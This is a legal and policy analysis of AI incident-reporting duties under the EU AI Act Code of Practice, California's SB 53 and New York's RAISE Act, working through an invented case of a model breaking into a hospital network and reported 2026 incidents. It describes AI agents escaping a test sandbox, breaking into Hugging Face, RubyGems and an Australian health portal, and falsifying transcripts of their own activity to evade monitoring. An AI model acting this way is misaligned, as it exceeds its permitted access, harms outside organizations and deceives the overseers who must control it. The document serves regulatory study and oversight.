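In New York, the report goes to the new office within DFS, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 10 November 2026, DIGIT launched an online registration portal for large developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). DIGIT will also oversee incident reporting, and the Attorney General has set up a separate AI unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

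New York's form could become longer than California's because, as DWT notes, DFS has broader rulemaking power than SB 53 gives its California counterpart.

### What the EU requires in a report

The Code lists nine items. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the other two can follow when the information is available. The next table fills them in for the version of the event in which the danger has passed.

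| Item in the Code | Entry for the invented incident | Available from the state reports? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 3 to 6 February 2027 | Start date only |
| 2. Harm and victims | One patient died; the hospital group had no access to records or scans for three days | The death only |
| 3. Chain of events | How the model left its assigned servers, entered the hospital network and disabled the systems, and how the outage delayed treatment | In outline |
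| 4. Model involved | Name and version | Yes, if the plain statement names it |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | The company's server logs and the hospital's network records | No |
| 6. Response so far and planned | Engineers stopped the model on 5 February and will restrict its access to outside networks | In part |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other hospitals that use the same remote-access software | No |
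| 8. Root cause analysis | "Not yet known" at first; later, the outputs, inputs and failed safeguards that led to the break-in | No |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Two occasions in January when the model tried to reach outside addresses | No |

The EU report can cover earlier events than the state reports, such as the near misses in the last row. The company must disclose these January attempts once it can reasonably assume that they are connected with the incident.

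The states require a company to explain why the event qualifies and to say whether it involved internal use. The Code's list requires neither, although a full account of the chain of events would normally show whether internal use was involved. A company that starts from its EU report therefore still has to add both answers.

The European Commission's Code asks signatories for this information "to the best of their knowledge", and a signatory that lacks an item must say so in the report. The amount of detail should match the severity of the incident. Signatories must also redact anything that other EU law requires them to redact, which in a hospital case would probably include the patient's name.

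The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting. The law firm act legal noted that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A company using the template should state the report's stage at the top, so that the AI Office does not mistake an initial report for a final one.

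The company may also have to send the report to an authority in the hospital's country. Recital 115, which explains the duty, refers to the Commission "and national competent authorities" without Article 55's qualification "as appropriate".

### Follow-up reports

In the EU, the company must keep reporting until it has resolved the incident. If it files its initial report on Wednesday 10 February, its first intermediate report is due four weeks later, on 10 March, and the next on 7 April. Filing the initial report earlier would make these updates due earlier too.

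The incident is resolved only when the hospital's systems are restored and the company has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks, for example by finding out how the model got past its restrictions and whether other copies could do the same. If the company completes that work on Friday 19 March, it does not owe the April report, and its final report is due 60 days later, on Tuesday 18 May. The final report must cover all nine items, including the root cause.

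Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. The company would have to keep the records behind its final report until at least May 2032.

California and New York require no further report and set no deadline for the optional amended one. New York officials with questions could call the first, second or third contact that a large developer must name in its disclosure statement.

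By the end of May, the AI Office would therefore have a root cause analysis and an account of the January warning signs, while Cal OES and DFS might still have only the few sentences they received in February.

### Who else can see the reports

A journalist could not obtain the state reports through a public-records request, because both acts exempt them. Both agencies can share the reports with other parts of government, but on different terms.

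When Cal OES and the California Attorney General pass on a report, section 22757.13(e) requires them to "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The section's list of recipients does not mention foreign authorities, and "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California agencies. It is therefore doubtful whether Cal OES could send the hospital report to the AI Office or to DFS.

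New York's office has more freedom to share reports. It may send them to "other governmental entities", taking into account factors such as the incident's severity and the need for coordination. The wording does not exclude California or the EU. The office must consider sending reports to the state Attorney General. It may, but need not, weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

A report that leaves New York remains exempt from New York's public-records law, but that law does not bind a federal agency or another state. California's exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES under SB 53, and a copy that DFS forwards might not qualify. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

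In the EU, the recitals to the Code, as published by the Future of Life Institute, place the reports under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests, to secure the data they collect, and to delete it when they no longer need it. These rules do not prevent the authorities from exchanging information among themselves or issuing warnings, so the AI Office could alert other hospitals to the weakness the model exploited.

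The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only under an arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. Without one, the AI Office could not send the company's confidential report to regulators in California or New York.

The states would inform the public of the incident mainly through anonymized annual summaries. New York's first summary is due from 1 January 2028, and California's summary for that year could also include a report filed in February 2027. Readers would still easily recognize a case in which an AI model shut down a European hospital and a patient died.

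### When an early report conflicts with a later one

The company will describe the same event several times, and each time it will know more. Suppose the danger continues and the company files its first EU report on Sunday 7 February, saying that it knows of no injuries and that the model probably used a stolen password. On 12 February it tells New York that a patient died. By 24 February, when it reports to California, engineers have found that the model used a password the company had left on a server. All three reports may have been honest, but together they could look like an attempt to play the incident down.

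The Code provides for corrections better than the state laws do, because it allows for gaps in reports and requires updates. Under the state laws, the developer has to decide for itself whether to amend a report. When an intermediate report to the AI Office corrects something the developer told Cal OES or DFS, the sensible course is to amend the state reports the same day.

An uncorrected mistake could also break the law. The RAISE Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or about how the developer manages that risk, and SB 53 has a similar rule. The prohibition is not limited to published documents, so it could apply to a statement in an incident report that the model was under control again. New York makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". To rely on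 this exception, the company would need a record of what it knew when it filed.

If the model had broken into the hospital at 16:00 on 3 February in California, it would have been 01:00 on 4 February in Brussels, so the state and EU reports could correctly give different dates for the same event. Keeping one internal timeline in one time zone avoids this confusion. The timeline is more useful if it also separates confirmed facts from suspicions and notes when the company learned each one.

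The most delicate question for the company's lawyers is why the event qualifies, because the company must write that it lost control of its model and that someone died as a result, perhaps before it has finished investigating. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the state reporting provisions include no such assurance. The RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible, such as a security flaw in the hospital's software. But the act also leaves existing legal remedies in place, and an exemption from public-records requests does not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its report if the patient's family sues.

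## What happened when real incidents tested the rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days and hurt nobody. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

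OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, although it may not have had to. California officials thought SB 53 did not require a report, and New York's act was not yet in force. OpenAI filed no formal EU report about a May incident and has not said whether it filed one about a June incident.

### Who learned of the breach, and when

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents got into Hugging Face's systems some time after 9 July and that OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. By OpenAI's account, then, it had known for at most 12 days when it told the public.

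| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Between 9 and 21 July | Hugging Face tells OpenAI about the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the breach |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed report |
| By 6 September | California's Attorney General opens an investigation |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |
| 30 September | The Attorney General serves a subpoena on OpenAI; the press reports a Federal Trade Commission probe |
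| 16 November | The Attorney General sues OpenAI |

According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the Commission confirmed OpenAI's filing but did not say when it arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under. The arrival date matters most for the EU deadline. Hennis took the report to be about OpenAI's agents using a German-language website as an improvised message board, not about the Hugging Face breach. However, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach but not of the website incident. Bastians and Herbosch also describe a report on the breach, so Euractiv's version is probably right.

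California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But SB 53 reports go to Cal OES, not to him. Because those reports are exempt from the public-records law, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI sent one voluntarily.

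OpenAI had no general duty to tell any federal agency. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, became involved only as an investigator, ten weeks after the public announcement.

### Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report

The breach does not easily fit any of the four outcomes in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. Bastians and Herbosch find nothing on the public record that points to a serious enough violation of fundamental-rights rules, though that could change if the five customer datasets held Europeans' personal data.

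That leaves "serious harm to property". Bastians and Herbosch explain that lawyers appear to understand "property", in the context of AI systems, as physical objects. The agents damaged no physical object, so on this reading OpenAI owed no report, no matter how many computers the agents entered.

The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, though their wording might cover only attacks on the developer. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Commission must also have meant attacks by models, because the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as an example, and a model that copies out its own weights is both attacker and target. The Code of Practice supports this reading, since it lists cyber offenses by a model among the systemic risks that signatories must address.

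The guidelines do not define "serious", but the Hugging Face breach was serious by any of the measures Bastians and Herbosch point to: the number of agents involved, their escape from controls that separated them from the internet and from each other, and some agents' falsification of the transcripts of their own activity.

#### The model that was never on the market

A second obstacle is that the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was not on any market. OpenAI described it as an internal model "not intended for public release". If no other model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that the AI Act did not apply.

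Agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were also involved. OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Whether Sol was "on the market" before the incident therefore depends on when one considers the incident to have started. Herbosch and Bastians note that some scholars think the release date matters little. These scholars hold that the act already binds a developer while it is building a model for Europe, but that regulators cannot enforce it until the model is released. The extra time that the act gives to older models would not have helped OpenAI, since it covers only those on the market before 2 August 2025.

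The definition covers a model that leads to harm "directly or indirectly", so Sol did not have to be the main cause. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once Sol's involvement had brought the incident under the act, OpenAI also had to describe the internal model, because a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. It also did not matter that OpenAI was running a test with reduced safeguards, since the act requires providers to test their models adversarially.

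#### The purposive and the literal reading

Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office and the courts to interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose. Incident reporting is meant to inform regulators about systemic risks that only the developer can see. Legislators wrote the definition for finished applications and never adapted it after adding the rules on general-purpose models. A literal reading would exclude many of the cyberattacks that the rules on models are supposed to prevent. The EU's Court of Justice interprets provisions by their context and objectives as well as their wording, so this approach would not be unusual.

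There are good arguments for the literal reading, however. "Serious incident" is a defined term, and the same definition governs reports on high-risk systems under Article 73. If it included cybersecurity breaches for models but not for systems, one definition would have two meanings. Legislators also did not add such breaches to the list when they amended Article 3 in 2026, after the Commission had published its guidelines. Above all, a provider that fails to report can face a large fine. Neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding, and a company should be able to tell from the statute itself what it can be fined for.

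The argument from the 2026 amendment is the weakest of these, because the amendment dealt mostly with other matters and legislators may never have considered the question. The argument about fines is harder to answer, but OpenAI would have struggled to use it to justify saying nothing, because it had signed the Code, which expressly names serious cybersecurity breaches.

According to Hennis, the Commission's spokesperson said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they intend to take. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the breach.

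### Why the state laws did not clearly apply

Three of SB 53's four categories are easy to rule out. The agents did not injure anyone by exposing a model's weights. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured as a result. The harm was far below the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Deception is the difficult category because it requires no harm. Some agents falsified their own transcripts, which looks like a way of getting around a developer's monitoring. The exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI was measuring the agents' cybersecurity skill, not trying to provoke deception. But the behavior must also have shown a "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and to models that evade their developer's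 control, and these agents did both. However, stealing test answers is arguably very far from a disaster that kills 50 people.

California took the narrower view, saying that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, criticizes the law in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, arguing that a developer cannot judge with confidence whether behavior has materially increased catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom has since asked state agencies, in Executive Order N-9-26, to recommend a broader definition.

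The institute also questions whether SB 53 covers the internal model. The law covers only incidents with a "frontier model", and public data does not establish whether this model was above the compute threshold. If it was below, an incident it caused would not be reportable even if someone had died, unless a larger model had also been responsible. The institute expects this problem to grow as more efficient training methods produce models below the threshold that outperform today's best.

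New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so OpenAI did not have to report to DFS in July 2026. An earlier start would probably not have changed that, because New York uses California's definition of an incident. The "demonstrable evidence" test, which legislators dropped four months before the attack, would have fitted the breach better.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

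### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials, according to Bastians and Herbosch. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used the registry, but said they did so for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

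Independent security researchers made the incident public on 11 September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, since the breach it did report was the most serious known at the time.

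That is plausible, but there are other explanations. OpenAI may not have known in May what its agents were doing, in which case the Code's five-day period would not have started then. It almost certainly knew by 11 September, so the period would have ended no later than 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. If RubyGems was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI was therefore late by the time the Commission spoke. The deadline would not have applied, however, if OpenAI was right that its agents did nothing harmful.

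In the other incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

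OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office. The breach's location would not have exempted OpenAI, because Article 55 does not require the harm to occur in the EU. Under the Code, reporting would again depend on whether the breach was "serious" and whether it involved a model covered by the act. The state laws are less likely to have applied, because unauthorized access to a health database is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or the model deceived its developer in the way the definition requires.

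The EU, California and New York duties require reports to regulators, not to victims, so none of them would have obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government. OpenAI has since notified victims on its own initiative. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September it had sent notices to 100 outside organizations whose security controls its models had bypassed, whose services they might have disrupted, or whose websites they had otherwise harmed.

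Bastians and Herbosch propose that the AI Office amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model are reportable, and to cover near misses that reveal a materially greater systemic risk. They also suggest rewarding companies that report, perhaps with a "safe harbor" from sanctions like the one in aviation. Such rewards would address the incentive problem that RubyGems illustrates, but not the problem of incidents that a company has not noticed.

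### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's Attorney General had no incident report to rely on, so he used his general powers to get information. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, according to his department's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), which also said that the department was monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law. Other states made their own demands. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 seeking answers about the breach, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

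A subpoena can cover much more than the four items in an SB 53 report, but a company can resist it. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

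Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

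The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances (interference with rights that a community shares). The caption does not cite SB 53, and the opening paragraphs, which set out the state's case, contain no allegation that OpenAI failed to send Cal OES a report.

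The state could still use SB 53 in a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under that law. OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its own internal policies is closer to a breach of SB 53's duty to comply with a published safety framework than to a breach of its reporting duty. A claim based on the reporting duty would be awkward for the state, which had already said that the breach fell below the threshold.

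The remedies also suggest that the reporting duty is not central to the case. According to Xinhua, Bonta is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money wrongly obtained, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 has its own penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups had brought a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and cites the Hugging Face and Australian breaches among its examples.

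### Did definitions matter more than deadlines?

The dates suggest that the differences in definitions mattered more than the differences in deadlines. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach by 21 July at the latest. If every regime's definition had covered the breach and New York's act had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report to New York by 24 July, to the EU by 26 July and to California by 5 August. The deadlines would have put 12 days between the first report and the last, whereas the definitions left California with no clear right to a report.

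California's 15-day deadline would also have added little warning, because OpenAI made its announcement within 12 days of learning about the attack. Cal OES could have read about the breach in the news up to two weeks before receiving the official report.

The RubyGems incident supports the same conclusion. The EU deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach was five days for both incidents, yet OpenAI reported only one. The difference was whether OpenAI thought, or was willing to accept, that the incident was serious enough, a judgment that a vague definition leaves to the developer.

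The Australian breach is the best evidence that deadlines matter too. OpenAI took a month to tell the government, twice as long as even California allows, because it wanted to finish its investigation first. If a reporting duty had clearly applied, a fixed deadline would have forced OpenAI to send preliminary findings to a regulator much sooner. Companies that set their own timing can take even longer. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

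In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, by its own account, did not know that it had lost control, so neither a broader definition nor a shorter deadline would have helped. All the reporting periods depend on what the developer knows, and the company learned of the attack from the victim. OpenAI did know about the 80 losses of control by the time it told the Attorney General. But unless someone was injured or a model's deception met the statutory test, SB 53 gave Cal OES no right to hear about any of them, and a 24-hour deadline would not have changed that.

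## How following a federal rule can satisfy the state duty

The breaches of 2026 exposed gaps in the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Developers may eventually be able to report under a federal rule instead. All three states allow this, but only after a state agency has named the rule as an acceptable substitute. The federal definition, deadline and recipient would then replace the state's for developers that chose this route.

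### California's clause, step by step

California's clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces. It has five steps:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
2. A frontier developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by following that document.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard.
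4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation.

Cal OES "may" designate a document, so it can decline even if a federal rule is plainly good enough. A developer could petition for a designation under California's general rulemaking law, and Cal OES would have to respond within 30 days, but it could still refuse. A new regulation also normally needs a public comment period of at least 45 days, so Cal OES could not easily designate a rule during an incident.

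The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to "assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". The purpose requirement would probably exclude a rule that produces similar reports for another reason, such as protecting investors. It is otherwise easy to meet, because any one of the three aims is enough.

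The developer's declaration does not need Cal OES's approval, but a company that follows the federal rule without declaring its intent to do so still owes Cal OES a report within 15 days.

The section sets no deadline for a developer to declare and no waiting period before it can withdraw. If a designated rule allowed 30 days to report, a company could in principle declare on the fourteenth day after discovering an incident and gain another two weeks. Cal OES might try to prevent this in its regulation, but the section only lets it designate documents, not set conditions for developers.

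Once a developer has declared that it will follow a federal rule to meet the state duty, California's Attorney General can act on a missed federal deadline even if the federal agency does nothing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that the penalty of up to $1 million applies when a large frontier developer fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, or breaks its own safety framework. It is less clear that the penalty would apply to other federal breaches, such as a failure to keep records.

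The wording on breaches is not limited to reporting. If Cal OES designated a broad federal statute that also required security testing, then under a literal reading, a developer's failure to test would also violate California law. Cal OES could avoid this by designating only the statute's reporting provisions.

Cal OES must revoke a designation if the federal document no longer passes the two tests. Until Cal OES does so, a developer that has declared its intent to follow the document remains protected, even if the federal government has weakened the rule. This protection could last for months, because repealing a regulation normally involves the same notice and comment period as adopting one.

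### What the federal route does not replace

A developer on the federal route counts as complying with "this section", which means section 22757.13. The developer would still have to publish a safety framework and send Cal OES quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, because those duties are in section 22757.12.

However, section 22757.13 also contains the 24-hour duty to warn an authority about imminent danger, so the federal route could replace that duty as well as the 15-day report. A developer following a federal rule with no emergency deadline might then not have to warn anyone urgently. Cal OES has good reason to reject such a rule, because it must compare the federal standards with all the reporting the section requires, including the 24-hour warning.

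The phrase "to the extent" could mean that the developer is protected only for incidents and duties that the federal rule covers, and must still report everything else to the state. But the words that follow refer to how fully the developer meets the federal standard, not to how much of the state duty that standard covers. On that reading, a developer that did everything a narrow federal rule required would owe California nothing more.

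Cal OES can designate only federal documents, not the EU's Code of Practice or New York's RAISE Act, so a report to the EU or New York never counts as a report to California.

A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026 takes a wider approach. It would let a developer meet a duty concerning safety protocols by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the AI Act's provision on codes of practice. An agreement with a US federal agency could also suffice. In California, foreign rules can influence the law only indirectly. The Department of Technology considers international standards when it recommends updates to SB 53, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

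The federal document also does not have to require any report to California. If it requires reports only to a federal agency, Cal OES may never receive one. Cal OES's annual summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it could omit those reported only to the federal agency. California's public-records exemption would not cover such reports either, so federal law would determine whether they stay confidential.

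### What counts as "substantially equivalent"

SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent". Congress was more specific in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which excuses a company from one federal report if it must send another agency "substantially similar information" within a "substantially similar timeframe". That wording requires comparing content and timing separately. SB 53 does not specify whether a federal rule must match California's on each point or whether strength on one point can make up for weakness on another.

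Three hypothetical federal rules show why this matters. Each requires or recommends a report to a federal agency, aims to reduce catastrophic risk and includes the 24-hour warning about imminent danger that the states require.

| Invented federal rule | Compared with California | Compared with New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report within 72 hours of discovery, but only deaths and serious injuries | Faster, but covers fewer incidents | Similar speed, but covers fewer incidents |
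| Report within 30 days of discovery, including weight thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody | Twice as long, but covers more incidents | Ten times as long, but covers more incidents |
| Voluntary guidance with a target of 24 hours from discovery and the states' definition of an incident | Faster, with the same incidents | Faster, with the same incidents |

The 72-hour rule would omit minor injuries and, more importantly, deception that has not yet harmed anyone. Cal OES would have a strong reason to reject it based on the wording of the test, which concerns "critical safety incident reporting". That term is defined by four categories of incident, and a rule that leaves out one of them does not require equivalent reporting.

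Cal OES could still argue that the rule is stricter overall, because officials would learn of the most serious events 12 days sooner. New York could not make that argument, because its deadline is already 72 hours.

The 30-day rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Cal OES might reasonably prefer late reports on many incidents to earlier reports on very few. But California would hear of incidents it already covers, such as a death after a loss of control, later than it does now or not at all, and the wider definition would not make up for that.

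Whether a 30-day federal deadline can be equivalent to California's 15-day deadline is a matter of judgment. It is much harder to argue that 30 days is equivalent to New York's 72 hours, so California could accept the federal rule while New York rejected it. A developer would then follow the federal deadline for California and the 72-hour deadline for New York.

The guidance raises fewer problems under the text of SB 53, which expressly allows guidance documents. The law refers to standards that a document "states" as well as those it "imposes", so the guidance can qualify without being binding. Once a developer declares that it will follow the guidance, failing to meet its standards violates California law.

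It is less clear what meeting a "target" would involve. If the guidance asks developers to report within 24 hours where practicable, a report after 30 hours might be acceptable with a good reason. A firm 24-hour limit would not allow this, and few developers would choose it over California's 15 days unless they were going to follow the guidance anyway.

A federal rule with a shorter reporting period is not necessarily faster, because the period may start later. If the 24 hours ran from the end of an internal investigation instead of from discovery, the report could arrive after California's 15-day deadline.

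Cal OES would make the first decision on all these points, and an interested party could then ask a California court to declare the resulting regulation invalid. Courts usually give an agency considerable deference when the legislature has delegated a policy choice to it, so a court might uphold a well-reasoned decision to accept the 30-day rule. It would not uphold a regulation that designated the EU Code, because the statute allows only federal documents.

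### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's clause (section 1422, subdivisions 8 to 10) closely follows California's. Illinois's clause is broader and harder for a federal rule to satisfy.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's role | May designate by regulation | May designate by regulation | Must designate on its website |
| Tests for the federal document | Equivalent or stricter reporting; aimed at catastrophic risk | Same two tests | Equivalent or stricter reporting and audits; equivalent approach to catastrophic risk |
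| Developer counts as complying with | Incident-reporting section | Incident-reporting subdivision | The act |
| State receives a copy of federal reports | Not required | Required | Not required |
| If the federal document stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the regulation | Agency must revoke the regulation | Agency must update its website |

#### New York's copies

Under the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, a developer that uses New York's federal route must send DFS copies of its federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". The developer would not have to write a separate report for New York.

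Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls this arrangement "federal reciprocity" and describes it as mirroring California's approach. The term is slightly misleading, because the federal government does not have to accept state reports in return. New York's arrangement also differs from California's because it includes a duty to send copies.

The copies would contain the information on the federal form, which might not include an answer to New York's question about internal use. They would also arrive on the federal schedule, so DFS would wait longer for them if it accepted a federal rule with a longer deadline.

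If the federal standard is voluntary guidance, the better view is that the developer's own declaration made it binding under state law, so the developer owes New York copies of its reports. A developer might claim that it owes none, because the duty covers reports "required by such federal standards" and guidance does not require anything. DFS could settle the point in advance through its general rulemaking power.

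#### Illinois's audit condition

Under section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's act, the Illinois agency "shall" designate one or more federal documents, in consultation with the state Attorney General. But the agency can designate only a document that passes every test, so it cannot designate any if none passes.

The audit condition is likely to be the hardest to meet. The federal document must require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits of both their catastrophic-risk assessments and their incident reporting. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, cover compliance with section 10 of the act, on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the act appears to require broader audits under the federal document than under Illinois law.

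Because of the audit condition, a federal incident-reporting rule that did not require audits would not satisfy Illinois's reporting duty in 2027, even if it had exactly the same definition and deadline. This would be true even though Illinois's own audit duty would not yet have begun. The same federal rule could satisfy the reporting duties in California and New York, neither of which requires audits.

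A developer that qualifies could gain more in Illinois than in the other two states, since it would count as complying with "this Act", not just the reporting section. Wilson Sonsini calls the safe harbor broader for this reason and because of the additional tests. It is unclear how much broader. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reads the safe harbor as covering the "corresponding requirements" of the act, which would leave in place any state duty the federal document did not address.

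That narrower reading is more sensible, because otherwise a developer that met a federal rule on reporting and audits could argue that it no longer had to follow Illinois's whistleblower protections. But the clause does not include the phrase "corresponding requirements", so the argument for the narrower reading depends on the words "to the extent", which are also uncertain in California's law.

Illinois law is also less clear about when protection ends. Its clause protects a developer until the developer withdraws its declaration, but does not cover the case where the agency removes a designated document from its website first. Protection presumably ends then, because the document is no longer designated. California and New York expressly end protection when the agency revokes its regulation.

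### How the clause entered state law

California's clause appears to date from the final days of the 2025 legislative session. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the bill as it stood on 2 September, shows incident reports still going to the Attorney General and does not mention a federal alternative among the major provisions. Amendments on 5 September redirected the reports to Cal OES, and the committee's analysis of the amended bill lists the power to designate federal documents.

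The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, a week after the amendments, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That left little time for public discussion of the clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have been able to update their positions. It commented briefly that the clause "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting".

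Some of the bill's supporters and opponents had reasons to welcome such a standard. Anthropic supported SB 53 but told the committee that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the 15-day deadline was inflexible because a company might not know all the facts by then. A designated federal rule that allowed more time could resolve that objection, if Cal OES found it equivalent.

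Governor Newsom gave the fullest explanation when he signed the bill on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), he wrote that if Washington adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California would need to align its rules with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He described the clause as a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting. He encouraged the legislature to follow federal developments and act if necessary on any further alignment, while maintaining SB 53's "high bar".

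The governor's message supports a strict reading of "substantially equivalent", because a federal rule that dropped the deception category would not "maintain" SB 53's protections. However, the statute's wording is looser, and a court would give more weight to the words the legislature adopted.

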